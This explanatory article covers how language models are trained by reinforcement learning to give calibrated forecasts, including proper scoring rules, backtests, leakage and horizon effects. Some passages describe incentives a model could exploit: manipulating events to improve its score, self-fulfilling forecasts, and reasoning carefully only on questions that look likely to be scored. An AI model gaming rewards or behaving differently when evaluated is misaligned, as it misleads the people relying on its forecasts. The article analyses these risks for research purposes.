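# Training language models to give calibrated forecasts on questions that resolve years later

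## What is a calibrated forecast, and why are distant questions hard to train on?

A probabilistic forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0% and 100%. Developers can train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make better forecasts. They pose a question, compare the model's probability with what happened, and adjust the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This works for questions about next month. A question about 2040 has no answer yet, and some questions never get one, so researchers have proposed substitutes for the answer, such as the model's own later forecast or the forecasts of other people and models. A substitute is useful only if the model scores best by giving its honest probability and can't raise its score by tampering with the substitute.

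Someone might ask in December 2026 whether a person will land on Mars before 1 January 2037. Starship, SpaceX's rocket for the trip, has reached orbit, but Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that it still has major capabilities to demonstrate before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. By the autumn of 2025, 379 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had put the median date of a first landing at January 2044, with a range from November 2036 to May 2057, according to the listing beside a related question, Kostas's *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (2022). The ends of the range are the quartiles of the crowd's forecast, a convention that Metaculus's *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) explains, so the crowd saw roughly one chance in four of a landing by late 2036.

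That 25% is a forecast. The question's *resolution* is both the moment it gets its official answer and the answer itself. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that forecasters receive their scores when the question resolves. The *horizon* is the time between forecast and resolution, here about ten years.

### Calibration and sharpness

A Mars landing in 2035 would not show that 25% was a bad forecast, since events with a 25% chance do happen. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 30% of the events she gives a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Only a long record can show whether she is. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure this with a calibration score, where zero is perfect. They group forecasts by stated probability, square the gap between that probability and how often the group's events happened, and average the squared gaps, giving larger groups more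 weight.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day, and compare forecasters there:

| Forecaster | Says on rainy days | Says on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always states the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knows the pattern, hedges | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

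Lower is better in each of the last three columns. The second forecaster only repeats the *base rate*, the overall frequency of rain. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The third forecaster is miscalibrated, because it always rains when she says 75%, yet her forecasts are far more useful. The refinement score captures this difference by measuring how mixed the outcomes are within each group of identical forecasts. The Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, is the sum of the calibration and refinement scores. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the same split holds for every "proper" scoring rule (defined below).

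Meteorologists call the base-rate forecast "climatological" and use it as a yardstick. It is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, as *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for yes-or-no questions means how close they come to 0% or 100%. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. A forecaster can be as sharp as she likes by being overconfident, so *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal as maximal sharpness subject to calibration.

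Language models show the same gap between calibration and usefulness. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 965 questions drawn from the news, of which 28.5% resolved Yes. Forecasting 28.5% for every question would have been perfectly calibrated on that set, with a Brier score of about 0.204. Before any forecast training, the starting model's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, but its forecasts were better overall, with a Brier score of 0.186 (lower is better).

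Forecasters can also be well calibrated without skill. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that a forecaster who randomises can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes and without knowing how the data arise. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is the better test of an expert.

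They still consider calibration useful, because a person who acts on calibrated forecasts has no reason to regret taking the numbers at face value. Miscalibration is also easy to correct afterwards. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing those forecasts to 40% removes the error without changing how they sort the days. Foster and Hart show how to do this day by day, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. But this needs a steady supply of outcomes, and somebody who starts collecting ten-year forecasts in December 2026 will have hardly any until 2036.

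### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Such a rule is *proper*, which means that when a forecaster reports her beliefs, no other report has a better expected score under those beliefs. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

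The two most common strictly proper rules are simple functions of the reported probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score: (p − y)². Lower is better.
- Log score: ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better.

Some papers use a Brier score that is twice as large, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. These include Gneiting and Raftery's paper and *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019). Scores from different papers can't be compared without knowing which version each paper uses.

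Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening and reports a probability r. With probability 0.7 her Brier score will be (1 − r)², and with probability 0.3 it will be r². Her expected score, 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², simplifies to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at r = 0.7. The table gives the expected scores for four possible reports. Its last column shows the linear score, a reward equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This rule is not proper, though it looks reasonable.

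| Report (belief: 70%) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, reporting 50% and reporting 90% worsen her expected score equally. Under the log score, reporting 90% worsens it more, and reporting 100% risks an unlimited penalty. Under the linear score, she does best by reporting 100%, as she would for any event she thinks more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the linear score for this reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

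A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give forecasters no reason to report their exact belief. For example, a rule that gives one point when the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens is proper, because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. But someone who believes 70% can expect 0.7 points from reporting 51%, 70% or 99%.

All strictly proper scoring rules rank the best possible forecast first. But as Waghmare and Ziegel note, two of these rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Since every real forecaster is imperfect, the choice of rule matters in practice.

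### What an honest forecaster can expect to earn

Training programs look for high numbers, so it is convenient to turn the Brier score round and use 1 − (p − y)² as the reward. Suppose that a forecaster believes p and reports it. With probability p the event happens and she loses (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and she loses p². Her expected reward is

1 − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = 1 − p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = 1 − p(1 − p).

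An honest forecaster's expected score is 0.75 at a belief of 50%, 0.79 at 70%, 0.91 at 90%, and the maximum of 1 at 0% or 100%. The curve is *convex*, which means it bends upwards like a bowl, and its lowest point is at 50%. An honest forecaster who is sure therefore expects a higher score than one who is in doubt.

Changing the scoring formula does not remove this effect. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, leaving aside some pathological cases, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex curve of this kind. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the event. An honest forecaster always picks the report whose line is highest at her own belief, so her expected reward follows the upper edge of these lines, which bends upwards. The curve's lowest point depends on the rule and need not be at 50%.

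This is mostly useful, because it rewards forecasters for gathering information. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, and an afternoon of research will move her forecast to either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. The research raises her expected reward from 0.75 to 0.91. But she would gain the same 0.16 by raising the event's actual probability from 50% to 90%, without learning anything, so the reward also gives her a reason to manipulate events.

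### Honest, accurate, calibrated

Honesty, accuracy and calibration are different properties, as the rain example shows. A report is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes, and accurate if it is close to the outcome. Calibration is a property of a whole record of reports. Somebody who knows the pattern of the rain but announces 50% every day is calibrated and dishonest. Somebody who says 50% because they have never noticed the pattern gives identical forecasts but is honest. The forecaster who hedges with 75% and 25% might sincerely be that unsure, in which case she is honest, miscalibrated and fairly accurate.

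Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, but the rule does not directly give them any knowledge. If a person's beliefs are fixed, the rule can affect only what they report. Honest reporting is harder to separate from knowledge in a language model. The model's "belief" is shorthand for the probability that its own processing of the evidence supports, and training can change that processing as well as the number the model reports.

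### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers, so it will reason differently and reach different forecasts when asked the same question several times. Reinforcement learning uses these differences to adjust the model. Suppose the model answers one question four times, with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. Under the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the answers receive 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, with an average of 0.70. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers so that the two above-average answers, and the reasoning that led to them, become more likely, and the other two less likely. Turtel and colleagues used this procedure with eight answers to each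 question and several proper scoring rules as the reward. The "best strategy" under a reward means the behaviour that this process tends to strengthen; the model need not want a high score.

One such step moves the model's forecast in the wrong direction about as often as the right one. Because the event happened, the step favours 80% over 60%, even if 60% was the best estimate anyone could have made. These errors cancel only over many questions. If the model is trained on a thousand questions that it cannot tell apart, and 600 of them resolve Yes, the upward and downward pushes balance when it forecasts 60%. Turtel and colleagues could train on 7,076 questions because each resolved within 7 to 90 days.

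### When the answer is missing

Every step of that procedure uses y, but the Mars question has no y until a landing or the end of 2036. A question can be in that position, or a worse one, for several reasons.

The mildest difficulty is that the answer comes late. A developer could write seven thousand ten-year questions now, record a model's forecasts, and train on the results in 2036, by which time the model would be long obsolete. Ten-year questions from 2016 already have answers, but a model trained on text up to 2026 may recall what happened instead of forecasting it. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts would still earn the highest expected reward despite the delay, but the reward would come too late to train the model. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) even groups long-term forecasts with information that can never be checked, because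 the people asking may not live to see the outcome.

Other questions never get an answer. Lehmann gives the example of a policy decision, where an expert can say what each option would lead to, but the government adopts only one and the consequences of the others remain unknown. Missing answers are harmless if they are missing at random. For example, if a coin toss decides which forecasts are scored, every expected reward is halved, but the honest forecast is still the best one. Lehmann makes the same point about any question with a fixed chance of verification.

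Forecasters can lose the incentive to report their true beliefs when the outcome determines whether they are scored. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and who can pay for a good forecast only if the firm survives. If the employee believes the risk is q and reports r, the reward used above gives her 1 − r² if the firm survives and nothing if it fails. Her expected reward is (1 − q)(1 − r²), which is largest at r = 0, whatever q is. Forecasts of global catastrophes have the same problem. The Metaculus question on when an AI catastrophe will happen, if one happens this century, is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2100. If there is no catastrophe, there will be no date to score, and after a bad enough one there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

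In the last case, the answer arrives, perhaps even on time, but the forecaster has influenced it. For example, investors and space agencies might consult a widely trusted model about the Mars question, see its forecast of 3%, and cut their funding, so that nobody lands. The model would then get an excellent Brier score. The calculation showing that honest reporting scores best held the forecaster's belief at 70% while her report varied, but here the report changes the probability it describes. Several forecasts may then be honest, in the sense that each would be correct once people had reacted to it. Under the Brier reward's convex curve, those farther from 50% score higher, regardless of whether anyone wants the outcome they help bring about.

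## How are language models trained to forecast now?

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*. Its developers then fix its parameters, so it doesn't learn about later events. To avoid waiting for answers, they ask the model about events after its cutoff whose outcomes are already known. Such a test is called a *backtest*. In December 2026, for example, they can ask a model with a mid-2025 cutoff about the autumn of 2025 and score its forecasts the same day.

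Developers collect questions whose answers became known after the model's training cutoff, and give the model only articles from before a chosen forecast date. The model forecasts each question several times. Developers score every forecast against the known answer and adjust the model to make the forecasts that beat the average more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a prediction market to train a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to match or surpass the accuracy of the leading models of the time. Later projects differ mainly in where their questions come from and how they reward the forecasts.

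### Writing questions from old news

Prediction markets and forecasting sites offer too few questions for large-scale training, and most of them have yes-or-no answers. Bad reasoning gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one language model to write questions from news articles and another to check them. The answers are short, usually a name or a place. For example, one question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko).

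They started from 248,321 articles from five news outlets, dated June 2023 to April 2025, and threw most of the questions away.

| Filtering step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three drafts from each article | 744,963 |
| The article settles the answer beyond doubt | 295,274 |
| Only the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| The wording no longer gives the answer away | 150,500 |
| The answer is not a number | 62,279 |
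| The question resolves after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The fourth step was needed because more than 40% of the questions that reached it contained the answer word for word, even though the question writer had instructions not to reveal it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After these giveaways were removed, training on the same amount of data improved the model. With all the filters applied, training on 10,000 questions worked better than training on those 30,000. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, also reports that performance drops without this curation.

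Answering questions automatically introduces some errors. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to write 1,499 questions and look up the answers a few months later. An expert checked 100 of them and found four mistakes: two answers were reversed, and two questions should have been voided. That is a good record, and the paper estimates that a smaller share of its questions need voiding than of Metaculus's human-written ones. But even rare errors matter for extreme forecasts. If 2% of answers are reversed, events with a 1% chance will seem to happen about 3% of the time, and a model trained on those answers will be rewarded most for forecasting 3%.

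### Supplying only earlier evidence

A forecaster needs recent news, but a search engine may return articles from after the forecast date. Chandak and colleagues instead searched a fixed archive of monthly news snapshots and used only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution. They gave the model the five most relevant passages. This raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points across the models they tried, and using more than five passages added little.

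In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, the model likewise received summaries of articles published before the forecast date. For a question about whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026, the forecast date was 3 December 2025, and the newest article in the prompt was from the day before. A separate program, which had no access to the forecasts, determined the answers from later news.

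### Comparing forecasts within a group

The usual method for making the above-average answers more likely is a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It scales each answer's update by the answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward.

In its original form, GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This removes the scoring rule's incentive for honest forecasting. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model answers 70%, 80% and 90%. The reward is one minus the squared error.

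| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 80% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 90% | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

Without the division, 80% has the highest average advantage, as it should, but with it, 90% does. If the event happens, the three rewards are close together (0.91, 0.96 and 0.99), and dividing by their small spread magnifies the differences about thirtyfold. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are far apart (0.51, 0.36 and 0.19), and the differences grow only about eightfold. The heavy penalty for overconfidence in the unlikely case that the event doesn't happen therefore loses most of its relative weight.

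In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect with the log score as the reward. They first trained a toy model on simulated questions with known probabilities. With the division, the model gave 99% to every event that was more likely than not and 1% to every other event. They then trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and about 4 without it. The model favored the correct outcome on nearly the same share of questions either way, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. Turtel and colleagues leave the division out, as do Chandak and colleagues.

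A single outcome is a noisy guide to an event's probability. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, avoided this noise by rewarding forecasts for being close to the current price on the prediction market Polymarket. That price serves as a *reference forecast*, which is another forecast used in place of the outcome. The model can then be trained before questions resolve, but it learns to predict the market price, including any errors in it.

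### Why a reward for correct answers breeds overconfidence

When developers train models on mathematics, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0, so training favours guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so there is no penalty for claiming to be certain of a guess.

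In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correctness alone, using questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. The trained model answered 63% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is what would happen if it claimed near-certainty every time.

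Their remedy is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |
| 80% | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 |
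| 100% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true chance that the answer is right, because only the squared-error part depends on the stated confidence, q. The correctness part is needed because, under squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, a model that gives an answer with chance p of being right, and states that chance as its confidence, receives p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

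The same construction fails with the log score, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the construction works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, provided correctness has enough weight.

Accuracy was 62% with the combined reward and 63% after training for correctness alone, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points instead of 37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points instead of 46. The questions were about facts, science and mathematics, and their answers already existed, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for forecasting. Yes-or-no forecasts don't need the correctness part of the reward, because the model's whole answer is a probability.

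### OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the 52,183 news questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They compared three rewards for the news questions. The first was correctness alone. The second was the same as Damani and colleagues' combined reward, which includes one point for a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues call this reward the Brier score, and higher is better. The third was the second reward plus another point for a correct answer.

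Training for correctness alone produced a negative average on this score, worse than stating 0% confidence every time. The second reward led to good calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, which is hardly better than the zero for "Unknown". The extra point for a correct answer raises that expected reward to 0.0525. With it, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no loss on the Brier score. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model's best strategy is still to state its confidence honestly.

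The final test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, all drawn from news outlets not used in training, and the researchers did not look at the results until the end. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, though some other large models were more accurate still. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of the models compared. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it improved but stayed behind a few larger models. Its forecasts for events up to 2028 also became more consistent with one another, though this does not show that they are accurate.

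The comparisons on the news questions and FutureX include only models with training cutoffs before May 2025. The paper's own questions all come from news, and some may be easier than they look because newspapers sometimes report events late.

### Why equally proper rewards train different forecasters

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule still matters in training by training GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same questions, changing only the reward. They used the Brier score, the log score, the *spherical score* and two rules from the *beta family*. The spherical score divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta rules give extra weight to errors in a chosen range, which is low probabilities for Beta(2,8) and probabilities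 near 50% for Beta(8,8). The table shows their results on the 965 test questions.

| Reward in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 9.5 points |
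| No forecast training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 11.0 points |

The rules agree on the best forecast but not on how much worse the others are. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 1% by 2.30 under the log score, while 60% beats 50% by only 0.18, about a thirteenth as much. Under the Brier score the two differences are 0.17 and 0.09, a ratio of about two. The log reward therefore puts much more weight on avoiding rash forecasts near zero. This wouldn't matter with unlimited training, but these models had only 200 training steps of 32 questions each, and training first corrects the errors that a rule penalizes most. Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes between low forecasts, and only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes, which probably explains why the model trained with it was poorly calibrated.

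Training with any of the five is clearly better than no training. The choice between the Brier and log rewards matters much less, and the small differences in score between them changed when those two runs were repeated with different random seeds. The model trained on the Brier score still made better use of the evidence, while the one trained on the log score still gave less erratic forecasts. A user who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model, since averaging removes much of the noise.

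Another reason to choose the Brier score is that it may make training more stable. The forecasting company Mantic trained the same GPT-OSS model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, it reports that training was less stable with the log score, perhaps because the log score's penalties are unlimited. Turtel and colleagues limited these penalties by treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, and any above 99.9% as 99.9%.

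Mantic's system uses research agents to collect evidence. The trained model then describes several scenarios, each with a probability distribution over when the event might happen, and a program uses these to calculate the probability that it happens before the deadline. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model scored marginally higher than Gemini 3 Pro, then the best general model in the test. Without the research and the scenario tool, training raised the score by 3 points instead of 7.

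The test results call for caution because the training questions ran to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of that year. Some of what the model learned in training may therefore have come from after the events in the test.

### Rewarding repeated forecasts on one question

In all of these projects, the model forecasts each question from a single date, using evidence that somebody else has collected. In autumn 2026, *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlphaBet, in which the model runs its own searches in a dated news archive, reads articles and does calculations. It forecasts the same question on several dates, with more news available each time, and each forecast gets its own Brier reward based on the final outcome. The model can therefore learn from several forecasts of one resolved event, including some made when little was known.

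One study trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 3,965 event-date pairs drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events. The events ended by February 2026 and the tests ran from March to May 2026, so nothing from the test period could have been in the training data. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and the Brier score here sums the squared errors over all of them, so the scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

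| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score on 230 test events (lower is better) | Most likely answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before forecast training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 42.8% |
| AlphaBet, one date for each event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with notes from earlier dates | 0.630 | 49.3% |

Training on several dates instead of one helped early forecasts most. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the question ended, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is encouraging for longer-range forecasting, although these early forecasts looked only a few weeks ahead. Notes from earlier dates didn't help, possibly because the reward for each forecast didn't credit notes that proved useful later.

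On this test, the model trained with OpenForecaster's method had a worse Brier score than before training, though the difference is within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues think the method did badly because it trains a model on evidence supplied in advance. When the model had to search for itself, it made about 8 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12 before training.

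When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those AlphaBet had found improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02, whichever model read them. Most of AlphaBet's improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and less from finding better evidence. AlphaBet and the larger models in the comparison still had much worse log scores than the crowd forecast.

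### How the future leaks into backtests

A backtest measures forecasting ability only if the model has no access to what happened later. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the model can get such access. The evidence it is given may contain later information, or its original training text may have included the outcome.

The evidence given to a model can reveal the answer even when a search engine restricts results by publication date. Newspapers update old articles, and the ranking of results may reflect what became important later. An archive of fixed snapshots avoids these problems. Late reporting is harder to deal with. If an article published on 17 July describes a decision made on 3 July, a question based on it will seem to resolve on 17 July, and articles from the two weeks before may contain the answer. Chandak and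 colleagues' one-month gap guards against such delays, and for their test questions they also searched for the earliest date on which the answer was known.

A model may have already seen the answers to its training questions, which is hard to rule out when its developer doesn't publish a cutoff date for its training text. OpenForecaster is built on a Qwen model with no official cutoff, and the model's most common answers when asked for one were October 2023 and June 2024. The only safe date to use is its release in April 2025, because it can't have learned from anything published later. All the test questions came after the release, but many of the training questions didn't, so training may have rewarded the model for remembering some answers instead of forecasting them.

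In a test, leakage makes memory and copying look like forecasting skill, and a small amount is enough to distort a comparison. Before forecast training, the model in Turtel and colleagues' experiment had a Brier score of 0.186. If leaks had let it answer 11% of the questions perfectly, its score would have been about 0.166 with no gain in skill, almost as good as its score after the best training. Leaks also favour models with later cutoffs, because their training data is more likely to contain the answers. Only questions that are still open when the model makes its forecast rule out leaks completely, but researchers then have to wait for the questions to resolve.

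### How the best systems compare with skilled people

Several live contests now provide such tests. Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is far too small a lead to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten finished above every AI system.

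The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems were in first, fourth and fifth place in its summer season on 20 August 2026. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on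 a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

Many of these systems combine several general-purpose models with elaborate research programs, so their success can't be attributed entirely to forecast training. Their forecast horizons are also short. A system appears on ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, Metaculus's summer comparison covered about four months, and Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within 90 days.

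## Does skill on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones?

The forecast training described so far used questions that resolve within weeks or months. A developer who wants good forecasts about 2036 could train a model on such questions and reasonably hope that the improvement carries over. A forecaster who is overconfident about next month is probably overconfident about the next decade too, and the remedy in both cases is to stay closer to the base rate when the evidence is weak. If training teaches a model this habit, the forecast horizon may not matter much.

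Calibration training carries over at least partly to unfamiliar questions. Turtel and colleagues measured their gains on questions the models hadn't seen in training, though these were of the same kind and had similarly short horizons. Damani and colleagues also changed the subject matter, though their questions weren't forecasts. Their reward for calibrated confidence removed about half of the gap between confidence and accuracy on the new subjects, compared with nine-tenths on questions like those in training.

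Long-range questions are also likely to depend on different factors. Whether a parliament passes a bill this month depends on vote counts and the calendar, and the safest guess is often that nothing will happen. Over ten years, slow trends and rare events matter more. An event with a steady 1% chance each month has about a 70% chance of happening within ten years, so a model that has learned to predict no change will badly underestimate it. Trends can also change direction, and a few weeks of news rarely show when they will.

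A model can also distinguish short-range questions from long-range ones, because each question includes its date. If training rewards only forecasts about the next few months, a model could become cautious on those and stay overconfident about 2040 without losing any reward. It might even reason carefully only on questions that look likely to be scored.

Training on a long run of past events does not by itself give a model practice at long-range forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that if the questions come in random order, later events reveal earlier ones. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then learns something about February before it forecasts March, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

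### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Two websites for amateur forecasters, PredictionBook and Metaculus, have published enough forecasts to compare horizons from one day to ten years. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analyzes more than 40,000 forecasts from each site, and accuracy seems hardly to depend on the horizon. The correlation between horizon and Brier score, where higher is worse, was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

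Comparing scores on short-range and long-range questions is misleading because people ask different questions at different horizons. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning tomorrow, and Switzerland a 3% chance of joining the European Union within ten years. Her expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.03. The second score is lower, and so better, only because the question is easier. The long-range questions that have already resolved are also not a fair sample of those people asked.

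Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question removes differences in question difficulty. When niplav did this, forecasts made closer to the resolution were generally more accurate on both sites. The rate of decline with longer horizons is much less clear. To estimate when forecasts become no better than chance, niplav fitted two kinds of curve to the PredictionBook forecasts and got 18 years from one and 75 days from the other.

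Language models' forecasts also get worse the further ahead a question resolves, and the best forecaster at one horizon may not be the best at another. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with prediction markets. Some models beat the market when more time remained before resolution, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news sooner. *LEAP* (2026) tests a method that builds a forecast from separate estimates instead of asking a model for one overall judgment, and the method's advantage grew with the horizon. If rankings and advantages change even over the short horizons in these studies, a test on one-month questions is weak evidence about which model to trust on a ten-year question.

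### Human forecasts scored after 25 years

Most old long-range forecasts are hard to score because they include no probability. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and without a stated margin of error, nobody can say whether the forecast should count as wrong.

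The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes and secessions. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers once the 25 years had passed.

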